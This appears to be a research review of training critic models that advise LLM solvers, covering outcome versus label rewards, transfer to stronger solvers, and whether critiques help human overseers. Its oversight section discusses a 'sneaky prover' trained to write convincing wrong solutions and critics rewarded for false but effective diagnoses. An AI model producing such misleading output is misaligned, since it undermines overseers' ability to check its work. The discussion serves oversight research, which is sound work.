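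The critics also differ in size, training data and computation. Agent-RRM has twice as many parameters, while Caddie was trained to give advice during a run, with Qwen3-4B itself as the solver. There is no result for an untrained Qwen3-8B critic, so the effect of Agent-RRM's label training is unknown. The comparison supports training a critic in the role it will have more strongly than it supports training on outcomes instead of labels.

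### Closer comparisons

A fair test would start both critics from the same model, use the same solver and tasks, and allow equal computation, including any used for labelling. Kim and colleagues' work on creative writing and research reports comes fairly close. They trained one solver with a critic rewarded for outcomes and another with a critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques. The first solver scored slightly higher on two measures but clearly lower on a third, so neither signal has a clear advantage. Both rewards came from a model judge, so this doesn't test outcomes that a program can check.

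RL4F provides a partial comparison with human labels. Training its critic with an outcome reward worked better than training it to imitate human-written critiques, for both summaries and plans. Outcome rewards also worked better in CTRL and in Xi and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but there the comparison was with imitating model-written critiques. None of the three gave both methods equal computation, since reinforcement learning required many additional solver runs.

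### Cost and coverage

CriticGPT's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of code without a model's help, so writing 10,000 would take more than 8,000 hours. Rating existing critiques should take less time, but someone still has to insert the bugs into the code.

Labels from a model take the least work to collect of the three sources. The critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* learned to imitate roughly 9,000 critiques from Opus, whereas training Caddie on multi-step questions required about 250,000 critiques, and a solver continued from nearly all of them. A labeller can also comment on several points in one recorded run, so developers don't have to restore the agent's files or rerun the agent from each point. This makes labels especially attractive for long tasks with expensive tools.

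Human critique labels also work when no program can check the answer, as with a summary or an explanation. McAleese and colleagues chose their method with such tasks in mind, although they trained mainly on code. An outcome reward can also cover such tasks if a judge compares revisions, as in RCO, but the judge's preference is then a label on the revision instead of the critique. Labeling revisions may be better, since people in the RCO study agreed more often about revisions than about critiques.

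### Is the diagnosis true?

Training on human labels can penalise a false statement directly. CriticGPT's raters could mark down an invented bug even if a solver would have ignored it. An outcome reward does not penalise false statements when the advice still works, as in CTRL's example of the circle of numbers.

But the penalty works only if the labeller recognises the falsehood. A rater who knows the inserted bug can check whether the critique found it, but not whether the other complaints are true, so a plausible but false complaint can still earn a good rating. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, but still many more than human reviewers. If people will read the critic's diagnosis, having labellers check each claim is worth the expense. DeepSeekMath-V2 took this approach by having experts grade its verifier's analyses as well as its scores.

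### The labeller's ceiling

A critic that only imitates is unlikely to do much better than the critiques it learns from, and it often does worse. Qwen3-32B gained 18.0 points and Qwen3-Next-80B gained 18.2 with general guidance from Opus. The best small critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* produced about a third of those gains. Unlike CTRL's supervised critic, these critics weren't imitating a writer who had seen hidden test results. They saw the same kind of information as Opus but were worse at the task.

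A critic trained on human ratings can become better than one trained on human-written examples, because people can recognise a better critique than they could write. This helps explain how CriticGPT's critiques could beat those of the contractors who supplied its training data. Inserting bugs into the code deliberately allows further improvement, because a contractor who knows about a bug can recognise a critique that finds it, even if they couldn't have found the bug unaided.

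A critic trained on outcomes is limited by the solver's ability to carry out its advice and by the accuracy of the check on the result, not by a human labeller.

### Starting with labels and finishing with outcomes

CTRL, RL4F and Retroformer all train the critic first by imitation and then on outcomes. Imitation makes early successes more likely and teaches the critic the required format. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, only 43.4% of the 8-billion-parameter critic's outputs followed the format before training, compared with 85.8% after imitation. Without imitation, reinforcement learning would waste many samples on critiques that the solver can't use.

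*Steer, Don't Solve* could become such a hybrid by replacing Opus's preferences with the results of using each critique. Its critic already writes ten critiques at each point for Opus to compare. The agent would instead continue from that point once with each critique, which would require ten continuations per point and a way to restore the agent's files.

Fan and colleagues combine the signals differently, by using their label-trained critic to help train the solver. In one version, the solver's reward is

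**R = correctness of the final answer + 0.3 × Agent-RRM's score**

Another version also has the solver revise its attempts using Agent-RRM's critiques during training. After training, the solver works without the critic. On GAIA, the solver reached 34.0% when trained on correctness alone, 36.9% with Agent-RRM's score added, and 43.7% with both the score and the critiques. The last version generates a revision for every first attempt, so some of its lead may come from the extra training attempts. In tests on mathematics and web search, weights between 0.2 and 0.4 on Agent-RRM's score worked best. Results fell slightly at 0.5, perhaps because the solver was starting to favour attempts the critic scored highly over correct ones.

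## Does the skill transfer to unfamiliar and stronger solvers?

A critic that helps only the solver it trained with needs retraining for every new model. Transfer would also make training cheaper. Asawa and colleagues calculate that training an advisor with a frontier model would take 32,000 calls (200 examples × 20 passes through the data × groups of eight) and cost thousands of dollars. They therefore trained with inexpensive solvers and switched to frontier models for testing.

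A critic can be used with a new solver, on a new task, or both. A new solver may be no stronger than the old one on a given task. For example, GPT-4o solves far more CodeContests problems than Qwen2.5-Coder, but the two perform about equally on MBPP+.

### CTRL with GPT-4o

Xie and colleagues trained their critic only with Qwen2.5-Coder, then had it advise GPT-4o. After five rounds of critique and revision, GPT-4o's accuracy was:

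| Benchmark | No critic (%) | Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder (%) | GPT-4o as its own critic (%) | CTRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 20.61 | 19.52 | 20.61 | 25.45 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.32 | 35.54 | 35.18 | 34.11 |
| MBPP+ | 77.67 | 76.08 | 76.61 | 77.94 |

The gain on CodeContests is about eight of the 165 problems per run, or about 5 points, averaged over five runs. This is smaller than the 8.4 points the critic added with its own solver, but its advice worked almost as well. Over five rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder fixed 10.0% of its wrong programs and broke 10.8% of its correct ones, while GPT-4o fixed 9.9% and broke 14.7%. The total gain shrank mainly because GPT-4o started with fewer wrong programs to fix and more correct ones to break. With the untrained critic, GPT-4o broke 31% of its correct programs, so much of what the critic learned with Qwen2.5-Coder about avoiding harmful changes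 carried over to GPT-4o.

On LiveCodeBench with GPT-4o as the solver, the trained critic did worse than the untrained one after both one round (33.39% against 35.36%) and five, although it had done better with Qwen2.5-Coder as the solver. The percentages imply a test set of 112 problems, so the gap after five rounds is between one and two problems per run and could be due to chance. With the trained critic, GPT-4o still broke fewer correct programs, but it also fixed fewer wrong ones. The critic's preference for slow methods may have contributed to the lower scores, since it had increased timeouts on this benchmark with Qwen2.5-Coder.

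### Caddie with three unfamiliar solvers

Polezhaev and colleagues trained Caddie's critics with Qwen3-4B and tested them with three larger solvers on the same 200 MuSiQue questions, running each question eight times:

| Solver | Search | No critic (%) | Untrained 4B critic (%) | Caddie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Supplied passages | 28.44 | 34.75 | 41.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Supplied passages | 46.63 | 45.31 | 55.94 |
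| Kimi K3 | Supplied passages | 38.56 | 34.44 | 51.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | Wikipedia | 19.94 | 20.50 | 20.75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Wikipedia | 26.69 | 23.69 | 27.50 |
| Kimi K3 | Wikipedia | 20.06 | 19.75 | 26.25 |

With supplied passages, the trained critic added 9.31 to 13.19 points, about half of what it added for Qwen3-4B but several times the standard errors of 2.5 to 3 points. With Wikipedia, it added 0.81 points for two of the solvers and 6.19 for Kimi K3, so only Kimi K3 clearly benefited.

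The Kimi K3 results also suggest that a critic's general ability may matter little here. With its own untrained critiques, Kimi K3's score on supplied passages fell to 30.19%, about 21 points below its score with the small trained critic. But even without a critic, Kimi K3 scored lower than Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model. The test accepts an answer only if it matches a reference answer after minor clean-up, and each run is limited to 8,192 tokens, so some of Kimi K3's failures may come from wordy answers or from reaching the token limit. A critic could fix both problems without understanding the question any better than the solver.

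Further runs show that the timing of a critique can affect how well the skill transfers. Polezhaev and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B one critique during a Wikipedia search task, from a critic trained with Qwen3-4B. The model scored 25.94% when the critique came at step 4 but only 19.06% when it chose when to request it, well below the 26.69% it scored alone in the main test. They published this case as an example of a fixed step beating advice on request, so it isn't typical.

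Good moments for advice also differ between solvers. A critique at step 3 had pushed Qwen3-4B below its unaided score on supplied passages, but advice from the same critic at the same step raised Qwen3-30B seven points above its unaided score, to 35.44%. This may explain why Polezhaev and colleagues found that critics trained on moments chosen by the solver transferred less consistently than critics trained on random steps, though both did about as well on the original task. A different solver requests help in different situations, and training on random steps probably prepares the critic for more of them.

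The skill also transfers from a larger solver to a smaller one. A critic trained with Qwen3.8-27B raised Qwen3-4B's score on supplied passages from 21.56% to 28.88% when the smaller model could request one critique. But matching the critic to the solver still helps, as Kim and colleagues found when they trained Qwen3-8B with critics adapted to other solvers.

### From cheap solvers to frontier models

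Asawa and colleagues moved their advisors from the models used in training to newer, more expensive ones:

| Task | Test examples | Solver in training | New solver | New solver alone | New solver with advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, right answers | 25 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | 50 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Coding, average steps | 49 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

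The tax result is the largest, but 18.4 points on 25 cases amounts to between four and five. GPT-5.2 also isn't much stronger than GPT-4.1 mini on this test, since GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone. The advisor added more to GPT-5.2 than the 12 points it added to its original solver. Asawa and colleagues expected an advisor to help its original solver most, but the difference here is less than two cases.

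Gemini 3 Pro needed 17% fewer steps on coding tasks and fixed about as many bugs as before. The abstract lists a 24.6% reduction for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The advisors also worked across companies. The coding advisor, trained with a Google model, cut OpenAI's GPT-5 from 8.1 steps to 7.1, with almost the same share of bugs fixed. The advisor that had learned people's preferred review lengths with GPT-4o mini raised the average reward of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.433 to 0.836. The reward is

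**R = 1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length)**

so 0.836 is what a review would earn if it missed the preferred length by about 20%. With its original solver, the advisor reached 0.94. Asawa and colleagues attribute such losses to advice that had become tailored to GPT-4o mini's responses.

### Do stronger solvers need a trained critic?

A gain for a stronger solver doesn't show that outcome training caused it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model solved 40.00% of the problems from two years of the AIME competition. A strong model solved 71.67% on its own and 75.00% with the weak model's critiques, a gain of two problems out of 60. Even a small gain means that a solver can benefit from a critic much worse at the task than itself.

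Training the critic raised scores on supplied passages by 7 points for Qwen3-30B, 11 for Qwen3.8-27B and 17 for Kimi K3, compared with using an untrained critic. For GPT-4o, it added 6 points over five rounds on CodeContests but nothing on LiveCodeBench.

Yu and colleagues give some evidence that how a critic is trained matters for strong solvers. LLaMA-3-70B made better revisions with feedback from critics trained with RCO, which rewards better revisions, than with no critique. It made worse revisions with feedback from critics trained with DPCO, a comparison method, than with no critique. Larger solvers also made better revisions from the same kind of feedback, which Yu and colleagues attribute to larger models being better at interpreting critiques and following instructions. So a strong solver can gain more from each good critique, even though it needs fewer of them.

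### New tasks for a familiar solver

Xi and colleagues trained critics on MATH, GSM8K and AQuA, then tested them on two unfamiliar sets with the same solvers. SVAMP consists of school word problems much like those in GSM8K. TheoremQA asks for applications of theorems from university-level subjects. The solvers' accuracy was:

| Critic | SVAMP, 3B (%) | SVAMP, 7B (%) | TheoremQA, 3B (%) | TheoremQA, 7B (%) |
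|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 80.3 | 15.1 | 19.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.7 | 83.0 | 15.3 | 20.5 |
| CTRL | 76.0 | 85.1 | 15.8 | 21.1 |
| Critique-RL | 78.3 | 89.7 | 16.8 | 21.4 |

The order of the methods stays the same in all four columns, but the gains depend on how similar the new task is to the training task. On SVAMP, which has 300 test problems, Critique-RL added 9.4 points for the larger solver, or about 28 problems. On TheoremQA, it added about two points for each solver, only 0.9 to 1.5 points more than supervised fine-tuning did. Better critiques seem to help little when solutions depend on theorems that neither model knows well.

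Asawa and colleagues tested a weaker property, whether an advisor does harm on tasks it wasn't trained for. Advisors trained to learn people's preferences left GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500 essentially unchanged. Frontier models also did no worse on mathematics, translation and code with advice from the review-length advisor. The advisors weren't useful outside their own tasks, but the solvers apparently ignored irrelevant advice. Bad advice that looks relevant can do more harm, since the untrained tax advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by almost 13 points.

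### New tasks and a new solver together

Polezhaev and colleagues tested both of their MuSiQue critics on the DeepDive and customer-service tasks that they used to compare Caddie with Agent-RRM. The tests with Qwen3-4B change only the task. Those with Qwen3.8-27B change the solver as well:

| Solver | Tasks | No critic (%) | Untrained 4B critic (%) | Critic trained on supplied passages (%) | Critic trained on Wikipedia (%) |
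|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | DeepDive | 26.95 | 28.91 | 29.10 | 34.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | Retail | 44.69 | 42.50 | 45.00 | 48.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | Airline | 31.25 | 31.88 | 37.50 | 36.88 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepDive | 48.83 | 46.09 | 44.53 | 49.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Retail | 50.31 | 53.75 | 59.06 | 58.12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Airline | 74.38 | 74.38 | 75.63 | 78.12 |

The trained critics raised the average in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was the critic trained on supplied passages, which lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success on DeepDive by 4.3 points. That drop is slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.6, so it may be chance. But untrained critics also hurt this solver on DeepDive, and Kimi K3's critiques lowered its score to 41.80%. Critiques seem to easily disrupt the work of a solver that already does well at web research.

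Individual gains are hard to trust because a single task is worth 5 points in the 20-task airline set and 2.5 points in the 40-task retail set. The overall pattern is more convincing, since the critic trained on Wikipedia beat the untrained critic in all six rows, by 3.7 to 6.3 points. That advantage changed little when the solver was changed as well as the task.

On the tasks they trained for, the critic that used supplied passages added 25 points and the Wikipedia critic added 11, but the Wikipedia critic was more reliable on new tasks. Much of a large gain in training may therefore apply only to the training task. Searching all of Wikipedia is also closer to web research, and it may require the critic to handle more kinds of failed search. There was only one critic of each type, so the difference could also come from the particular training runs.

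### What carries over?

**Missing knowledge.** An advisor may have learned facts that the new solver also lacks. Kalamang translation fits this explanation well:

| Solver | Alone (chrF) | With advisor (chrF) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 |

Solvers with less prior knowledge gained more, and all three finished within three points of one another. The review-length task is an even clearer case of transfer, because once the advisor has learned that someone wants 1,000 words, any solver that can follow instructions can use that fact. This kind of transfer is useful but narrow, and it disappears when the solver learns the same facts.

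Caddie's gains in customer service are harder to explain this way, because its critics never trained on airline or shop rules. In one airline task, a passenger with the cheapest ticket type could move to a cheaper nonstop flight only after upgrading the ticket. The agent found this rule and the cheaper flight with either critic. With an untrained critic, it then treated the temporary upgrade charge as exceeding the budget and passed the passenger to a human. With the trained critic, it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight, which more than recovered the upgrade charge.

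The Kalamang scores could also have converged because the advisor wrote most of each translation and the solver copied it. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 42.4 after direct training on the task, so a small advisor could plausibly supply good translations. *DeepCritic* (2025) documents this problem in mathematics, marking a rival critic's results as biased because that critic produced the correct answers itself. The paper's own critic, with 7 billion parameters, helped a solver with 72 billion.

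Copying could also explain why Caddie helped the unfamiliar solvers less with Wikipedia than with supplied passages. All three started below the 49.69% that a directly trained model of the critic's size had reached with supplied passages, but none started below the 19.69% that the same model reached with Wikipedia. That second score may understate how well the Wikipedia critic could answer the questions itself, because the directly trained model was never trained on Wikipedia. A simpler explanation for the smaller gains is that Wikipedia searches often miss the necessary page, so good advice has less effect.

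In customer service, the solver is much less likely to have simply copied the critic. Qwen3-4B, the critic's base model, solved 31% of the airline tasks alone, while Qwen3.8-27B solved 74%. If the larger model had simply followed a critic at the smaller model's level, its score should have dropped sharply.

Polezhaev and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia critic's advice on DeepDive by type. Qwen3-4B, which tends to stop before it has enough evidence, gained most from advice to make a specific search. Qwen3.8-27B, which tends to keep searching after it has found the answer, gained most from advice to answer. The critic apparently learned to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, which is useful to solvers with opposite weaknesses. If it had only learned to correct its original solver's habit, it would have told every solver to search more.

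But the evidence for the larger solver is weaker than it looks, because the critic saw the run before choosing its advice. Suppose a solver finds the necessary evidence in half of its runs, answers correctly in 80% of those, and fails in all the others, so its overall success rate is 40%. If the critic advises it to answer only after it has found the evidence, the advised runs succeed 80% of the time even if the advice has no effect. Advice to search has the opposite bias, because the critic gives it to runs that still lack evidence. The small solver's gain from search advice is therefore more credible.

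One published comparison has this problem. The task was to find the title of a paper on growing semiconductor devices. The agent with the trained critic had already retrieved the right title when the critic told it to answer. The agent with the untrained critic was following a different paper before it received any advice. Their different results are therefore weak evidence of a difference between the critics.

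**General diagnosis.** A critic may also learn to recognise mistakes that many models make. In programming, where the CTRL critic's prompt forbids direct solutions, the best evidence for this is that Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o have almost identical repair rates. GPT-5.2's gain on taxes may have the same source, because the solver receives the complete filing instructions and still misapplies them. Diagnosis alone doesn't explain why the CTRL critic lost its advantage on LiveCodeBench, but so few problems are involved that the loss may be due to chance.

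### An experiment to separate the explanations

Developers could save the state of many runs at random steps, using both small and large solvers, and continue each run several times from the same point. Random choice of what the solver receives would remove the selection problem:

| What the solver receives | What a gain over no message would support |
|---|---|
| Only "keep searching" or "answer now", as the critic judged | Better decisions about when to stop |
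| The critic's advice on a different task in the same domain | Domain knowledge or useful general habits |
| Only the critic's own answer to the task | Copying |
| The critique without answers, exact actions or advice to stop | Diagnosis |
| The full critique | All of these together |

Running the same tests with the untrained critic would show which of these gains came from training. For example, if an outcome-trained critic mainly improves decisions about when to stop, its short message should do nearly as well as its full critique.

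Comparing solvers would provide a further check. Gains from supplying missing knowledge should be smaller for solvers that already know the domain's facts. Gains from solvers copying the critic's answer should occur mostly on problems the critic can solve alone. With advice about when to stop, "keep searching" should help the small solver and "answer now" should help the large one.

Such a test needs more tasks than most studies of transfer have used. In Polezhaev and colleagues' experiment with a retrained critic, 200 questions with eight runs each gave a standard error of 2.35 points for the difference between two conditions. With DeepDive's 64 questions, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, too large to detect most of the gains on new tasks. Testing six conditions, including one without a message, would take 200 × 8 × 6 = 9,600 continuations per solver, less than a twentieth of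 the number used to train the MuSiQue critic.

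## Does feedback that helps a model also help a human overseer?

The critic wasn't trained with human readers, who usually need something different from a critique than a solver does. A solver needs text that leads it to a better result, and an outcome reward measures only whether it gets one. An overseer, who decides whether to accept a model's work or how to rate it, needs to know whether the work is flawed, how badly, and on what evidence.

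### Two critiques that each help only one reader

Suppose a solver writes a binary search in Python whose loop stops one step too early, so it fails to find 7 in the list [7]. The critic writes that the midpoint calculation overflows on very long lists, and advises using Python's bisect module instead. Python's integers don't overflow, so the diagnosis is false. But the solver follows the advice, the new function passes every test, and the critique gets a reward of 1. An overseer who believes the critique will think the old function was safe for short lists, and may not recheck the results that function has already produced.

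Suppose the task is to find the shortest delivery route, and the solver's program always drives to the nearest remaining stop. The critic objects that this can give a longer route than necessary. With stops 1 km east, 2 km west and 5 km east of the start, the program drives 11 km when 9 would do. The objection is true, and an overseer can check it in a minute. But if the solver can't write an exact method that runs fast enough, every revision fails, and the true critique gets no more reward than a vague or invented one.

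Outcome rewards also give the critic no incentive to report how serious a fault is. If a program must pass every test to earn the reward, a misplaced space in its output reduces the reward as much as a fault that deletes a customer's records.

### What critiques did for human reviewers

Researchers built critic models to help people before they built most of the critics trained on outcomes. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned a model on human-written critiques of short summaries. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. When a summary contained a flaw that its human writer had hidden on purpose, labellers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without.

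The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unaided labellers, so the help didn't simply make labellers accept more false complaints. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, but labellers saved no time and most of the additional flaws were minor.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can state the flaws it detects. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In one, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the scores lead to better choices than the critiques, the model is detecting something it doesn't put into words.

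The scores did better on summaries and a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries showed no sign of closing with larger models. Part of it may arise because a model can score a summary lower when its style matches a labeller who tends to write worse summaries, rather than from hidden knowledge of flaws.

Outcome training could narrow this gap, since a critic gets more reward when its feedback helps the solver find the flaw. But some solvers can find the flaw themselves once they are told that something is wrong, and a critic trained with such a solver gets little extra reward for naming it.

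McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a code critic, on human ratings and gave reviewers its draft critiques to edit. Reviewers wrote much more comprehensive critiques with this help than they did alone. The edited critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of unaided reviewers. Reviewers often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

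McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much reading the critique helped, because the 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted a complaint because it sounded right. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into human labels.

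Both critics learned from human examples or ratings. Their results show that a model's critiques can help people, but not that training a critic on whether its feedback improves another model also produces critiques that help people.

### Code reviewers in everyday use

CriticGPT read short pieces of code. The reviewer that Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* can search a whole repository and run code. OpenAI trained it as part of its Codex models, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. Trębacz and colleagues want it to show a comment only if the expected benefit is worth the reader's time:

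**value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose a true finding saves a human overseer 30 minutes, checking any finding takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10 through lost trust and needless changes. A comment that is 60% likely to be correct then saves an average of 18 − 10 − 4 = 4 minutes. At 40%, the average is 12 − 10 − 6 = −4 minutes, so the critic should leave the comment out. The same comment might be worth giving to a solver whose revisions a program will test anyway.

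OpenAI treats training code-writing models and reviewing code for people as separate design problems. The automated checks used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms, and can use extra information about the task. The reviewer for people has to work without that information and raise few false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a single verifier for both settings risks failing in both.

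They report that authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate resembles an outcome reward without the tests, because it measures whether the reader acted on a comment rather than whether the comment was true. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) likewise treats an applied edit, a closed discussion and a repaired fault as three different outcomes.

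A larger study of public projects has the same limitation. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python repositories. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The strongest predictor of resolution was a code suggestion that the developer could apply directly, while long and complex comments were resolved less often. People, like solvers, seem to act more readily on a finished change than on an explanation, so training a reviewer to maximise resolved comments would reward it for supplying code.

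Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 112 of them, the developers had made the criticised choice on purpose, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment without closing the discussion. The sample is small and probably unusual, since developers replied to only about 7% of unresolved comments. But it shows that an overseer often has information about the code's purpose that the critic lacks.

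Overseers who read the same critique may also judge less independently. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread could mean that the critique anchored the raters' judgements, though four ratings of one paper are too few to establish this.

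### Does training for correctness keep text readable?

Reinforcement learning for correct answers can make a model's writing much harder for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were right.

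Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores how convincing they are. Each round works like this:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover it should write right solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it should write wrong ones that do.
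3. Reinforcement learning updates the prover in both roles, and its new solutions become training material for the next verifier.

Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch. The prover's reward is

**R = v if v > 0 and the solution suits the role; −v if v > 0 and it doesn't; −1 if v ≤ 0**

If a solution from the helpful prover scores 0.8 above average, it earns 0.8 when it's correct and −0.8 when it's wrong. Even a correct solution earns −1 if it scores below average.

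After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems correctly. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Contractors found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds. This suggests that solutions that mislead a small verifier also mislead people, but the finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

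These experiments concern solutions rather than critiques. A critic is rewarded only if another model can understand its critique, which is a safeguard the correctness-only model lacked. But text that a solver can use may still be hard for a person to check. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. CTRL's critic and solver are also the same size, so by analogy its reward may do little to keep critiques readable for people. Even so, the published critiques read like ordinary code reviews.

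### Is CTRL evidence for scalable oversight?

Scalable oversight means helping people judge model outputs that they couldn't reliably judge alone. Xie and colleagues claim that their critic provides evidence for scalable oversight because its feedback improved programs written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The CodeContests results do suggest that a model can learn to give useful feedback on work better than its own, an ability many oversight methods need.

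However, the CTRL experiment doesn't test what makes oversight difficult, which is that the overseer is usually less capable than the critic. GPT-4o, which reads the critiques in CTRL, is a stronger programmer than the critic, so it can ignore a false diagnosis or turn a vague hint into a working program. A person who couldn't have written the program may also be unable to tell which of the critic's complaints are true.

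GPT-4o was also trying to write correct programs. An overseer may have to review work from a model whose mistakes are hard to find because training rewarded it for looking right. A fairer test would have the critic review programs from a model trained like Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover. CTRL's critic learned from tasks with test cases, but people most need help with work that tests can't check.

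The critic does better than chance when judging JudgeBench's pairs of GPT-4o answers, which is closer to the overseer's task. But nobody measured whether reading the critiques would help a person judge those answers more accurately.

### The case that useful advice has to be true

Defenders of outcome training can reply that these counterexamples are rare. A long program can be changed in thousands of places, and advice that points to the wrong one will seldom fix it. Suppose a critic's diagnosis is true 60% of the time, and the solver succeeds after 50% of the true diagnoses but only 5% of the false ones. Then 94% of the critiques that lead to success contain a true diagnosis. The expected reward is 0.45 higher for a true diagnosis than for a false one, so outcome training would strongly favour true diagnoses without anyone checking them.

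The argument weakens when the critic's advice works even if its diagnosis is wrong. If the critic usually recommends a complete rewrite, the solver might succeed after 40% of the false diagnoses. Only 65% of successful critiques would then contain a true diagnosis, and a true diagnosis would raise the expected reward by just 0.1. CTRL's critic tends to cause large rewrites. Telling an agent to stop searching and answer can also help, and this requires no diagnosis of a particular error.

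Saunders and colleagues found some evidence that critiques people find helpful also help models. They sampled several critiques of a summary, picked the one that the model predicted people would find most helpful, and had the model use it to revise the summary. For larger models, these revisions appeared to beat revisions made without a critique, although the results were noisy and the advantage may disappear when both methods use the same amount of computation. The study is weaker evidence that critiques that help models also help people, which is what an overseer would need from a critic trained on whether its feedback improves a model's output.

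CTRL's results on the reverse are mixed. Reinforcement learning made its critic reject fewer correct programs, which would help an overseer, but also approve more faulty ones. The argument for true diagnoses probably holds for local faults that need a specific repair. For rewrites and advice about when to stop, developers would have to check the diagnosis separately.

### Rewards that could serve both readers

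For code, the simplest addition is to require evidence that a program can check. The critic would have to give an input on which the solver's program fails, and a sandbox would compare the output with that of a reference program. A reviewer could then confirm the fault in seconds. A possible reward is

**R = (1 if the revision is right) + 0.5 × (1 if the input exposes a fault) − 0.5 × (share of the critic's factual claims that are false)**

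Experts, or a model trained on their grades as in DeepSeekMath-V2, would have to check the claims. The reward would rank critiques of faulty programs like this:

| Critique | Revision | Evidence | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True diagnosis, solver repairs the program | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| False diagnosis, solver repairs the program | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| True diagnosis, solver can't repair the program | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
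| Invented fault, program stays broken | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A true diagnosis would now earn a full point more than the overflow story in the list-search example, and a full point more than an invented fault in the route example, even though no revision succeeds there. The reward still doesn't depend on severity. Developers could add a term for it by planting faults of known severity, as CriticGPT's contractors did. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover, rather than people, could supply such faults.

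Where no program can check the work, a small judge model could stand in for the human reader. The critic's reward would be the increase in the probability that the judge assigns to the correct verdict. If the judge thinks a faulty proof is 50% likely to be wrong before reading the critique and 90% likely afterwards, the reward is 0.4. Developers would still need to know the correct verdicts for the training examples, and would probably need a second critic that tries to mislead the judge. When Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, human accuracy did not improve significantly, though this result also comes from the flawed pilot.

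Another option is to leave the critic unchanged and train a second model to rewrite its output for people. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this for solutions, training a translator to put a fixed solver's solution into a form that is easier to check without lowering the system's accuracy. Whether people find the result easier to check hasn't been tested. A translator for critiques would help with dense or badly organised text, but not with the overflow story, which is already clear but false.

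### Measuring both uses on the same critiques

Researchers could give the same critiques to solver models and to people to test how far feedback that helps one also helps the other. They might take 200 programs, half of them faulty, and have four critics each write one critique of every program. All four critics would start from the same model: one would get no further training, one would be trained on outcomes, one on human ratings and one on a combined reward. Experts who know the faults would mark each diagnosis as true or false.

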